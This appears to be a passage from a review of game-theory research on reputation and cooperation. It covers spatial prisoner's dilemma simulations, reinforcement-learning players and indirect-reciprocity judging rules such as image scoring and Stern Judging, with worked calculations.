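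A player's exploration rate, the share of its moves made at random, also depends on its reputation. The rate is 2% at baseline, rising when the player's score is below its neighbours' average and falling when it is above. At the strongest setting, the model's formula gives a rate of 39% for a player with a score of 0 among neighbours with 100, and 0.1% for a player with 100 among neighbours with 0. Since defectors have the low scores, this rule disrupts defection far more than cooperation.

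At b = 1.5, three reputation weights lead to three different outcomes:

- At w = 0.1, most players defect. The remaining cooperators live in small compact clusters, and scores are generally low.
- At w = 0.6, cooperators with high scores alternate with defectors with low scores, like the squares of a checkerboard. About 60% of players cooperate.
- At w = 0.9, nearly everyone cooperates. The few defectors have low scores and cooperating neighbours.

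The checkerboard is the reverse of a cluster. Each cooperator has defectors on all sides, and each defector exploits four cooperators.

To explain it, Li and colleagues compare what a player gets in one round from each of its two moves. With n cooperating neighbours, its payoff is n if it cooperates and bn if it defects. Cooperating therefore costs (1 − w) × n(b − 1) in fitness. Below 50 points, the score changes by +δ or −1, and above by +1 or −δ, so cooperating always leaves the player δ + 1 points better off. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 4b, that is worth w × 4b(δ + 1)/100. The two amounts are equal when n has the critical value

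n* = [w/(1 − w)] × 4b(δ + 1) / [100(b − 1)]

A player does better by cooperating if fewer than n* of its neighbours cooperate, and by defecting if more than n* do. For b = 1.5 and δ = 3, the second factor is 24/50 = 0.48. At w = 0.6 this gives n* = 1.5 × 0.48 = 0.72, so a player with no cooperating neighbours should cooperate and a player with four should defect. On a checkerboard, every player has either zero or four cooperating neighbours. At w = 0.9, n* is 9 × 0.48 = 4.32. A player has only four neighbours, so cooperating should always be better.

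The derivation does not hold at the ends of the scale. A player with 100 points stays at 100 if it cooperates and drops to 97 if it defects. A player with 0 points stays at 0 if it defects and rises to 3 if it cooperates. Settled players are at these ends, where the difference between cooperating and defecting is δ instead of δ + 1.

| w | n* in the middle of the scale | n* at the ends | Simulated outcome |
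|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Mostly defectors |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.54 | Checkerboard |
| 0.9 | 4.32 | 3.24 | Nearly all cooperate |

The correction makes no difference to the checkerboard, but it reverses the prediction at w = 0.9. With n* at 3.24, a cooperator with a full score and four cooperating neighbours gains by defecting, which gives it a fitness of 5.838 in that round instead of 5.8.

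The simulated players cooperate anyway, probably because they take later rounds into account. After defecting, the player has 97 points. If it then cooperates again, it has 98 points and a fitness of 5.692, 0.108 less than if it had never defected. A discount factor of 0.8 reduces this loss to 0.086, still more than twice the 0.038 it gained by defecting. The Q-table can capture the loss because the entry for cooperating after a defection feeds into the value of defecting. By this calculation, full cooperation at w = 0.9 requires a discount factor above about 0.35.

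The formula also predicts the same best choice at w = 0.1 and w = 0.6. The number of cooperating neighbours is a whole number, so for any n* between 0 and 1 a player should cooperate if no neighbour does and defect otherwise. But the advantage of cooperating is harder to detect at w = 0.1. There, a player with no cooperating neighbours gains 0.024 in fitness by cooperating, while a single neighbour's change of behaviour moves a defector's fitness by 1.35. At w = 0.6 the two figures are 0.144 and 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.8, each new reward replaces most of the old estimate, so chance events easily outweigh the small advantage at w = 0.1.

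A perfect checkerboard would have 50% cooperators, not 60%. Li and colleagues attribute the surplus to low scorers who explore more, cooperate and recover their reputation. Random moves alone nearly explain it. If defectors on the checkerboard make 39% of their moves at random, they cooperate in about 20% of rounds, which raises the overall share of cooperation from 50% to 60% even if none of them becomes a cooperator.

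The reported neighbour statistics fit this reading. A cooperator's neighbour has a 97% chance of being a defector, and a defector's neighbour has a 95% chance of being a cooperator. Both figures are based on the same links between cooperators and defectors, so both can be right only if the two groups are almost equal in size. The classification is probably based on players' usual behaviour rather than their latest move.

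The checkerboard also depends on using the weak prisoner's dilemma, which any positive w turns into a snowdrift game. In the form with r, a learner with four neighbours gives up 4r in payoff by cooperating, however many of them cooperate, so one-step incentives would favour either cooperation everywhere or defection everywhere.

### Why learners need a larger reputation weight

Accumulated reputation largely cancels out when a learner compares two of its own moves, because it adds nearly the same amount to the reward for either one. The two moves leave the learner's score only a few points apart, whereas an imitator compares its whole score with a neighbour's, and the gap between a settled cooperator and a settled defector is 100 points.

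The next table applies this to a player with four cooperating neighbours at b = 1.5, with reputation scaled to 4b. It shows the weight above which the cooperators around a lone defector are fitter than the defector, for the imitator, and the weight above which cooperating brings more fitness than defecting in a single round, for the learners.

| Player | Score difference | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|
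| Imitator, settled scores | 100 | 0.33 |
| Learner, δ = 3, middle of the scale | 4 | 0.89 |
| Learner, δ = 3, full score | 3 | 0.92 |
| Learner, δ = 1, middle of the scale | 2 | 0.94 |
| Learner, δ = 1, full score | 1 | 0.97 |

For learners, the number of points per move matters as much as the weight. In Li and colleagues' runs at w = 0.6 and b = 1.6, cooperation rises quickly as δ passes 1 and then levels off.

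In some cases, learners need a smaller weight than imitators do. In the weak game, a learner with no cooperating neighbours benefits from cooperating at any w above zero, while a lone cooperator among imitators needs w above 1/5. Reputation makes it easy for learners to start cooperating when their neighbours defect, but hard to continue once those neighbours cooperate too.

The one-step comparison underestimates how much slow, far-sighted learners cooperate. By that comparison, a player in Du and colleagues' model with a full score and four cooperating neighbours should need w above 0.83 to cooperate at b = 1.05, yet cooperators fill most of the lattice at w = 0.3 when α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. Du and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate preserves the influence of accumulated reputation. A settled cooperator in these runs tries defecting only about once in 200 rounds, and each trial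 corrects only a tenth of the error in its estimate of what defecting is worth. That estimate may therefore still reflect a time when the player was defecting, with a low score and uncooperative neighbours. The two-player results show that such learners can also cooperate without reputation, so reputation may explain only part of the cooperation.

Li and colleagues likewise find that low learning rates (α) and high discount factors (γ) generally favour cooperation. When they combine adaptive exploration with asymmetric scores, cooperation stays high for all values of α and γ from 0.1 to 0.9.

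### Reputation without the reward

Li and colleagues also ran their model at w = 0, where reputation adds nothing to fitness but still determines how much each player explores. Compared with a fixed exploration rate, cooperation was higher when low scorers explored more and lower when high scorers explored more. Adding asymmetric scores raised cooperation further. With a fixed exploration rate, scores would have no effect at w = 0, so the asymmetry can help here only by changing how much each player explores.

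Reputation can therefore raise cooperation without any bonus for a good score. But the exploration rule also favours cooperation. A defector that acts at random cooperates half the time, while a cooperator with a good score rarely tries defecting. For imitating players, the equivalent would be mutation that mostly turned defectors into cooperators.

As the baseline exploration rate for all players rises from near zero, cooperation increases slightly, then falls sharply, and finally approaches 50% as all moves become random. Stronger asymmetry in the scores makes the fall smaller and makes it start at a higher exploration rate.

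### Players who learn to rate one another

In all these models the modeller decides that cooperating earns points. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the players work out the ratings themselves. Each of 400 players on a lattice has two neural networks. One chooses whether to cooperate, given the player's own reputation and its neighbours'. The other rates the neighbours. A player's reputation, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it scales the player's payoff:

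reward = payoff × [(1 − w) + w × reputation]

The rating network learns to give ratings that lead neighbours to treat its owner better. It compares what the player earns from each neighbour with the player's average over all neighbours. The printed formula sums these differences over the neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them one at a time. A penalty discourages ratings that differ from those of other players. Cooperation is highest when this penalty is small but not zero.

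The results for two prisoner's dilemmas separate the effect of seeing reputations from the effect of being paid for them.

| What reputation does | Cooperation at r = 0.1 | Cooperation at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; players see only past moves | 0% | 0% |
| Players see it, but rewards stay the same | 95% | 0% |
| Players see it, and it scales their rewards | 100% | 98% |

In the milder dilemma, information about reputation is enough to produce nearly full cooperation. This is stronger evidence for reputation than anything in the weighted-sum models, because here a good score adds nothing to a player's reward and helps only if neighbours respond to it. In the harder dilemma, the information is not enough, and cooperation depends on the modellers' decision to scale payoffs by reputation.

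The ratings themselves emerge from learning. By the end of training, defectors have reputations below 0.1, while cooperators average about 0.75 even at a temptation of 1.37. No one told the players to value cooperation, but they earn more from cooperating neighbours, so it's not surprising that they learn to rate those neighbours higher. Ren and colleagues explain where the scoring rule could come from, but they still assume that a good score benefits the player who has it.

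The players' reward also has the sign problem of product fitness. When an exploited cooperator's payoff is negative, a good reputation makes the loss worse. Cooperation therefore struggles early on, when players cannot tell cooperators from defectors and defectors spread without losing much reputation. Small clusters of cooperators survive until the ratings become more accurate, and then the clusters expand.

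### How far the results depend on the update rule

Without reputation, the learners studied by Ren and colleagues hardly benefit from the lattice. Cooperation stays below 25% across the range of prisoner's dilemmas, even when exploited players lose nothing. This result is less surprising in light of studies of other update rules.

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) simulated a wide range of games with several rules for copying neighbours. They compared lattices with random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few, fixed partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lattice's benefit to cooperation practically disappears under every rule except unconditional imitation, where a player always copies its best-scoring neighbour. Even under that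 rule, the lattice does much better than a random network only when players have six or eight neighbours, because a lattice with four has no triangles of connected players.

This contradicts Hauert's 2002 survey, in which the benefits of spatial structure seemed almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues blame the survey's short runs, which they estimate lasted less than a tenth of the time needed to reach a steady state.

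Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, tested myopic best response, in which a player makes the move that would have earned it most against its neighbours' last moves, rather than imitating a neighbour. A Q-learner comes close to this rule if it ignores future rewards and quickly replaces its estimates. When the simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the outcome was practically the same on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks as in a well-mixed population. This must happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply whatever the neighbours do.

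Spatial structure can have a larger effect in the snowdrift game. On a lattice with eight neighbours, best response produces more cooperation than in a well-mixed population when cooperating requires a large sacrifice, and less when it requires a small one. Averaged over all snowdrift games, the level of cooperation is the same in both populations. The checkerboard fits this pattern. At w = 0.6, players following the one-step incentives in a well-mixed population would settle where the average number of cooperating neighbours equals n*. Since n* is at most 0.72 out of four, fewer than 20% would cooperate. The lattice raises this to at least half by allowing neighbours to take opposite roles, not through clustering.

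In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez propose as a general rule that the network makes no difference to cooperation when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. They compared imitation, best response and a simple form of reinforcement learning on artificial networks of 1,000 players and two real communication networks. The final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network under most kinds of imitation, but not under the rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for players who respond only to what their neighbours do.

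Unlike Q-learners, their learners do not estimate future rewards. They repeat moves that met their aspirations and avoid moves that fell short. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found that Q-learning and fixed update rules can give qualitatively equivalent results on lattices with empty sites and moving players. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which network reciprocity did appear among learners, but only when they played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

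A model in which learners do take account of their neighbours' payoffs fits the general rule from the other side. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use the form of the game with r on a lattice of 100 × 100 players. A player's own score has no direct effect on its reward. Its neighbours' average score, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, determines how much it cares about their payoffs:

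reward = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × neighbours' average payoff

Payoffs here are averages over four games. By cooperating, a player gives up r of its own payoff and raises each neighbour's by (1 + r)/4. Cooperating therefore brings the higher reward if

ρ > 4r / (1 + 5r)

At r = 0.47 the right-hand side is 0.56, so once scores have settled, a player needs at least three cooperating neighbours out of four to reach it. Below r = 1/3, two are enough. In this model, cooperation becomes more attractive as more neighbours cooperate, whereas in the weak game with a reputation bonus it becomes less attractive. As this would suggest, cooperators form clusters here.

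Up to r = 0.42, the whole population can end up cooperating. At r = 0.47, some runs end with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survives the early losses. Cooperation again requires a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Close to the threshold, cooperation can fall almost to zero and recover only after about 100,000 steps, which is as long as Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran their simulations.

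Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. Players in their model gain nothing from their own good scores, but the model assumes instead that they value the payoffs of neighbours with good reputations. Among neighbours with perfect scores, a player's reward consists entirely of those neighbours' payoffs, which cooperating always increases.

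## Indirect reciprocity and what makes a good reputation valuable

In most of the models so far, a good reputation helps its owner because the modeller wrote it into fitness or into the learner's reward. In theories of indirect reciprocity, success means payoff alone, so a good reputation helps its owner only if other players choose to help those who have one. Its value therefore depends on their behaviour and can be zero.

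### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Players meet in random pairs and almost never meet the same partner twice. In each pair, the donor can give up some of its own payoff to give the recipient a larger benefit. A donor's image score rises by one point when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. At the end of a generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherit the threshold but not the score.

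In one run with 100 players, the benefit was ten times the cost and each player had 2.5 encounters on average. After 166 generations only one threshold remained, and every player helped anyone with a score of zero or higher. They therefore helped newcomers and refused players who had refused more often than they had helped.

To find out when this works, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values. A player is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. A discriminator helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. It knows a recipient's score with probability q and helps when it doesn't know. All other players always defect.

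Consider what a donor gains by helping once. It pays the cost and has a good score until its next turn as a donor. Players are donors and recipients equally often, so on average it will be a recipient once in between. Its score matters in that encounter only if the other player is a discriminator who knows it. If d is the share of discriminators, this happens with probability d × q, and a good score then brings a benefit that a bad one would not. Helping therefore pays if

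d × q × benefit > cost

The left-hand side is the value of a good reputation. It is largest when everyone discriminates. Then d is 1 and the condition becomes

q > cost / benefit

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, players must know each other's scores more than a third of the time for cooperation to evolve. Nowak and Sigmund compare this to Hamilton's rule, under which altruism between relatives evolves if their relatedness exceeds the same ratio of cost to benefit.

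The calculation assumes that another encounter will follow. If a generation may end after any round, some players are never rewarded for their last good deed. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must then exceed (q × benefit + cost)/(q × benefit − cost), even if everyone discriminates.

| Chance of knowing the score (q) | Share of discriminators needed, very many rounds | Average rounds needed, everyone discriminates |
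|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 11 |
| 1/3 or less | Impossible | Impossible |

*Calculated for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.*

The middle column is a tipping point. Discriminators displace defectors if they start above it and disappear if they start below it.

Larger groups make scores harder to know. When about ten randomly chosen players observed each encounter, strategies that help newcomers made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

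### Why image scoring breaks down

A discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad score for it, just as the defector did. Suppose everyone discriminates and knows every score. With the same benefit and cost, a discriminator who refuses to help a recipient with a bad score saves 1 but loses a reputation worth 3. The discriminator would do better to help the defector, but if everyone did that, defectors would no longer lose anything by defecting.

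Nowak and Sigmund were aware of this drawback, and their longer simulations show its effects. With occasional mutation, the population cycles endlessly. Discriminators replace defectors, and unconditional cooperators then spread among the discriminators by chance, because the two behave alike when there is nobody to refuse. Defectors return once discriminators become too rare.

In the simplified model with a fixed number of rounds, frequent invasion attempts by defectors protect cooperation. A small invasion at the right moment removes unconditional cooperators faster than discriminators and then fails, which leaves a population that is harder to invade.

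Mistakes do more damage. Suppose again that everyone discriminates and knows every score, but 2% of attempts to help fail. A player whose attempt fails becomes bad, and the next donor to meet it refuses to help and becomes bad too. A donor ends up good only if its recipient was good and its attempt to help succeeded, so the share of good players shrinks by 2% each time everyone has been a donor once. After 34 turns each, the share has roughly halved, and it keeps falling toward zero.

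*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* lists Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) among the studies that found that image scoring could not stabilise cooperation when intended help sometimes fails. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) reached the same conclusion in *A tale of two defectors*. They also found that cooperation becomes stable if players judge each other by "standing", which takes into account why a donor refused.

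Reputation scores in the spatial models mostly work like image scores, since they rise with cooperation and fall with defection regardless of who the neighbours are. Such scores can penalise a player for refusing to cooperate with defectors, but this problem rarely arises in the spatial models because a player makes the same move against all its neighbours and cannot refuse only the defectors.

### Rules that excuse a justified refusal

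The solution is to consider the recipient's reputation as well when judging an act. Two such rules, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, differ from image scoring as follows.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
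| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under either of the last two rules, refusing a defector saves the donor 1 and does not harm its reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules with this property by testing all 4,096 pairings of 16 ways of acting with 256 ways of judging. Eight pairings, now known as the "leading eight", produced high cooperation and resisted invasion by any rare alternative strategy. All eight let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without penalty and let a bad donor regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient.

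Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, replace this kind of search with a formula that holds at any error rate. In each situation, a donor does better by helping if

(rise in the chance of a good reputation) × (long-term value of a good reputation) > cost

A discriminating strategy is stable if this condition holds for good recipients and the reverse holds for bad ones. Image scoring cannot satisfy both, because helping raises the chance of a good reputation by the same amount in either case. Helping a bad recipient doesn't raise that chance under Simple Standing, and lowers it under Stern Judging.

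Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate that a good reputation is worth exactly one benefit (here 3) in the long term when everyone discriminates and observers ignore the donor's own standing. If observers record the wrong verdict with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. Stern Judging therefore remains stable as long as 3 × (1 − 2μ) is above 1, which means that less than a third of verdicts are wrong. With 2% wrong verdicts, 98% of players are good under Stern Judging, whereas half would be under image scoring.

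Impatience makes a good reputation less valuable in the same way anonymity does. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), players value each round at a fraction γ of the previous one. If they nearly always know one another's reputations, all of the leading eight are stable when γ exceeds cost/benefit, which is again one third in the example.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, widened the search to 1,048,576 pairs of strategies and judging rules. They also tested the pairs in more games, covering all prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts (in which the best reply is to copy one's partner) where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. A cluster of 1,024 pairs was highly cooperative and clearly more stable than the rest. In each of these pairs, good players help the good and refuse the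 bad, and observers approve of exactly those acts that the strategy prescribes when the partner follows it too. Only two of the leading eight, including Stern Judging, belong to the cluster.

The other, called Consistent Standing, is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in every game they considered when errors are very rare. Its players cooperate whenever their own reputation is bad, even with a bad partner. In some snowdrift games, this contrite strategy can invade a population that uses Stern Judging. When two bad players meet there, a contrite newcomer cooperates while its partner defects. Observers disapprove of the newcomer's cooperation, so it spends two rounds as the only cooperator before it regains a good reputation. A resident in its place would get one round of mutual defection and then one of mutual cooperation. The newcomer does better if twice the lone cooperator's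 payoff is more than those two payoffs combined. In the spatial models, any positive bonus for settled reputations turns the weak prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, so a judging rule that works only in the usual donation game might fail on those lattices.

### When observers disagree

All these results assume that everyone holds the same opinion of a given player. This assumption matters much more for rules that depend on the recipient's standing than for image scoring. Two observers who see a donor refuse to help will agree about the donor under image scoring, but under Stern Judging they will agree only if they have the same opinion of the recipient.

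Suppose everyone uses Stern Judging and watches every act, but mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help, 2% of the time. Two observers who agree about the recipient will disagree about the donor if exactly one of them misperceives the act, which happens about 4% of the time. If they disagree about the recipient, they will nearly always disagree about the donor too, so disagreements pass from one player to the next and are rarely resolved. Starting from full agreement, two observers disagree about 28% of players after ten rounds of judgements and about 40% after twenty. In the long run they disagree about half, as they would if each judged at random.

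Players then cannot earn a good reputation by helping, because about half of the observers approve whether a donor helps or refuses. Helping still lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return on average, so defectors do better, even though every player is trying to discriminate.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight in this kind of setting. With perception errors, most of the eight were no longer stable. Even where one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. Twenty years earlier, Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was closer to how people judge one another, but warned that an observer might mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one and that the error could spread.

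Later work offers partial remedies. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) find that cooperation can be stable if players keep finer scores than good and bad, so that one misperceived act need not change an opinion. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) cites recent research in which tolerance has a similar effect, because observers who overlook some bad behaviour disagree less. But the two most general results, by Glynatsi and colleagues and by Peña and colleagues, assume shared opinions, and Peña and colleagues leave private judgement to future work. The theory is therefore much more secure for communities with a public record or efficient gossip than for those where people rely mostly on what they saw themselves.

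### What a good name is worth among defectors

If nobody discriminates, the value of a good reputation, d × q × benefit, is zero. This result isn't specific to image scoring. In the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues, the long-term value of a good reputation is zero in any population where nobody helps anyone, so the left-hand side of their condition is zero under every judging rule. Universal defection is therefore stable under all of these rules, including the leading eight, because a lone cooperator pays the cost of helping and gets nothing back, even if observers judge it to be good.

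A fixed reputation term in fitness rewards a cooperator equally among defectors and among cooperators. With weighted-sum fitness, four neighbours and a full reputation worth B = 6 in payoff units, a cooperator whose score has settled gets 1.5 for each cooperative act. If each act lowers its payoff by 1, cooperation is advantageous everywhere, and universal defection is no longer stable once scores have settled. By contrast, a good reputation in the image-scoring example is worth 0 among defectors, 0.6 if a fifth of the players discriminate and 3 if they all do.

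Nowak and Sigmund ran one set of simulations that was close to a control for this difference. Players decided whether to help based only on their own scores, not the recipient's. Scores still rose and fell, but nobody rewarded a good one, and fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in cooperation. When players also considered the recipient's score, between 55% and 80% of encounters did.

Players who depend on others' responses also have no reason to collect more reputation than they need. In simulations where everyone knew all scores and strategies could cap the score they aimed for, the most common strategy stopped helping once its own score reached 1. When only some players saw each act, the cap rose to 4, because players had to repeat good deeds that few had witnessed. Under weighted-sum fitness, by contrast, every extra point is worth the same until the score reaches its maximum.

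The labels "good" and "bad" also play different roles in the two theories. Peña and colleagues could treat two systems that differed only in swapped labels as one, because players in both would behave identically. A society in which discriminators help "bad" players, and players become "bad" by helping, is as cooperative as one with the usual names. In a weighted sum, a "good" label adds directly to fitness, so if the modeller reversed the scoring and left the formula alone, the same term would reward defection.

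Indirect reciprocity can still replace defection if something first carries discriminators past their tipping point, as mutation and chance sometimes did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. A lattice might make this easier. At a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, discriminators must make up a third of the population if players meet at random and know all scores, but a small cluster could give its members that share of discriminating neighbours while almost everyone else defects. This can be tested with models in which players on a lattice use reputation to decide whom to help or whom to play with. In some of these models, players also judge acts by the recipient's standing.

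Product fitness falls between the two theories. It also has a tipping point, but for a different reason. A cooperator's good score helps it only if its neighbours cooperate, whether or not they notice the score.

### Is the reputation term an assumed subsidy?

If cooperating raises a score and the score raises fitness, the modeller has built in a reward for cooperating. Cooperation spreads when the reward is large enough, but this is hardly a discovery about reputation, and calling the reward reputation doesn't explain where it comes from.

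The objection is strongest for high reputation weights, where cooperators win without clusters, discrimination or any reaction from their neighbors. At smaller weights, the models can still show how a limited reward interacts with clustering, how long an old reputation protects a player who has just started defecting, and when a checkerboard forms. But these findings are about the effects of a reward, and would be equally true of a cash payment that followed the same score.

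Defenders can reply that a fitness term may stand for benefits that a well-regarded person gets outside the modelled game, such as better partners, credit, protection or a job. Partner choice is the best-developed version of this idea. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let players choose whom in their group to help, or help no one, instead of assigning recipients at random. Image scoring with random pairs produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection, whereas partner choice led to nearly complete cooperation.

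Partner choice removes the main weakness of image scoring, which is that a donor lowers its own score by refusing to help a defector. With partner choice, the donor can help someone else instead. This makes discrimination easier to sustain and a lasting advantage for well-regarded players more plausible than the early theory suggests.

But the advantage still comes from players who choose their partners. If B stands for access to partners, it should rise with the number of people who prefer good partners and fall to zero if nobody does. A constant B is reasonable if the choosers are outsiders, such as employers who hire from the village but don't play its games, or if discrimination is already well established and the model is meant to show only what happens next. A constant B can't explain how cooperation first arose among players who ignored reputation. Field studies are needed to determine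 whether the returns to status are large enough to make B realistic.

A second defence takes the imitation rule literally. People may copy those they admire as well as those who earn a lot. The reputation term then describes how people learn, so it doesn't have to come out of anyone's payoff. An admired cooperator's behaviour can spread even when a neighbouring defector earns more. On this reading, w measures how far people follow esteem instead of earnings, and experiments could estimate it.

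This is a better defence of the imitation models than the appeal to outside benefits, but it replaces one assumption with another. The models assume that cooperation earns admiration and that admiration attracts imitators. That leaves open whether players who copied only high earners would do better and gradually replace the others. At high w they probably would do better, at least in payoff, because a player who ignores reputation can exploit those who imitate cooperators. The defence also doesn't apply to the learning models, where players don't copy each other. For the reward in those models to be real, players must either receive something for their scores or enjoy being well regarded for its own sake.

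On balance, the objection holds against the claim that a fixed term explains the origin of cooperation, but it is weaker against the claim that existing esteem can help cooperators persist. The second claim depends mainly on whether B is realistic, and few of the simulation papers compare their weight with any measured benefit.

### Who pays for the bonus and the monitoring

In indirect reciprocity, other players provide the reward for a good reputation. When a player with a good reputation receives 3, a donor gives up 1, so the pair gains 2 overall. A fitness bonus instead adds payoff that no player gives up. If the bonus represents a real transfer, someone has to provide it, and more cooperation may not leave the population better off.

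Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, study this problem for rewards and punishments from other players or an institution. Their calculations show that long-run social welfare, the population's total payoff after the costs of the incentives, can decrease while cooperation becomes widespread. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) look for the incentives that maximise welfare instead of cooperation.

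Cooperation can win without making the population better off. Suppose the benefit is 1.1, the cost is 1, and each player plays four games per round in a well-mixed population. Cooperators need a bonus of just over 4 to win, and full cooperation gives each player 0.4 more per round than universal defection. If a tax on the players funds the bonus and a tenth of its value is lost along the way, the loss is also 0.4, which cancels the gain. With greater losses, a fully cooperative population is poorer than one made up of defectors. Average fitness in a simulation would not show this, because it would include the bonus without subtracting the tax. If the benefit is 3, full cooperation brings in 8 per player, so the same system could lose far more and still be worthwhile.

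Under the copying interpretation, no player gives up payoff to provide the bonus, so this particular worry disappears. Average payoff, rather than average fitness, is then the right measure of welfare.

Learning reputations also takes effort, though most models make scores free and visible to all. If discriminators had to give up even a little payoff to learn each score, they would gain nothing useful from it in a population with no defectors, and unconditional cooperators would avoid the loss. The random drift that undermines discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's model would become steady selection against them. The exposers in the earlier lattice model, who give up payoff to publicise others' conduct, face the same kind of free-riding.

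Shen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, study a weak prisoner's dilemma with four strategies. Two are unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Players using the other two, called cooperative exiters and defective exiters, pay a fee to find out the opponent's type and leave if the opponent is a defector of either kind. Otherwise, cooperative exiters cooperate and defective exiters defect. A player who leaves gets a small fixed payoff, and the opponent gets nothing.

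| Player's strategy | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against cooperative exiter | Against defective exiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defector | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative exiter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defective exiter | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

*Player's payoff for b = 1.5, a monitoring fee of 0.4 and an exit payoff of 0.6.*

In a well-mixed population, universal defection is the only stable state if the payoff from leaving is less than the cost of monitoring. If the payoff is greater, other strategies can invade a population of defectors, and the population settles into a mixture of all four strategies whose proportions depend on its starting composition. With the values in the table, 22% are cooperators, 11% are cooperative exiters and 67% are defectors or defective exiters.

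Everyone in this mixture averages one third of a point per encounter, compared with 1 point under full cooperation. A player who always left without monitoring would earn 0.6 points, but the model doesn't include that strategy.

On a lattice, cooperation can survive even when the exit payoff is smaller than the monitoring fee. At b = 1.5 and a fee of 0.4, cooperation collapses if the exit payoff is only 0.1. At an exit payoff of 0.4, the strategies form a cycle in which defectors invade cooperators, cooperative exiters invade defectors, and cooperators, who pay no fee, invade cooperative exiters. At 0.9, defectors disappear and defective exiters replace them in the cycle.

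Shen and colleagues describe the exit payoff as compensation for the cost of using reputation information, not as a passive subsidy for taking part. Unlike the usual reputation bonus, it also goes to defective exiters. But it also makes a population of defectors open to invasion. A single cooperative exiter among defectors earns 0.2 per encounter, which is the 0.6 exit payoff minus the 0.4 cost of reputation information. Its good reputation adds nothing to this payoff. As with a fixed reputation term, escaping universal defection depends on a payment from outside the game.

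## Spatial models where reputation guides choices instead of adding to fitness

In theories of indirect reciprocity, discriminators use reputation to decide whom to help. On a lattice, players can also use it to decide whose behaviour to copy, where to live and whom to play with, while fitness still depends only on payoff. If cooperators can displace defectors in such models, reputation can help cooperation spread without being added to fitness.

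Reputation can reverse defection by guiding choices instead of adding to fitness, but only within limits. In the cleanest test on a full lattice, it raises the temptation at which cooperators die out from 1.066 to 1.14, far below the 1.5 at which some weighted-sum models still produce widespread cooperation. Choosing partners by reputation seems to help cooperators more. The newest models put reputation back into fitness, so they can't show whether guiding choices is enough on its own.

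### Whom to copy

*Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) uses the weak game with four neighbours. Every player starts with a reputation of 1 and gains a point each time it cooperates. Defecting leaves its reputation unchanged.

Each player also has a fixed probability p, drawn at random between 0 and 1, of recognising its most reputable neighbour. If it does, it compares itself with that neighbour, and otherwise with a random one. It then decides whether to copy the chosen neighbour by the usual imitation rule, with fitness equal to payoff alone.

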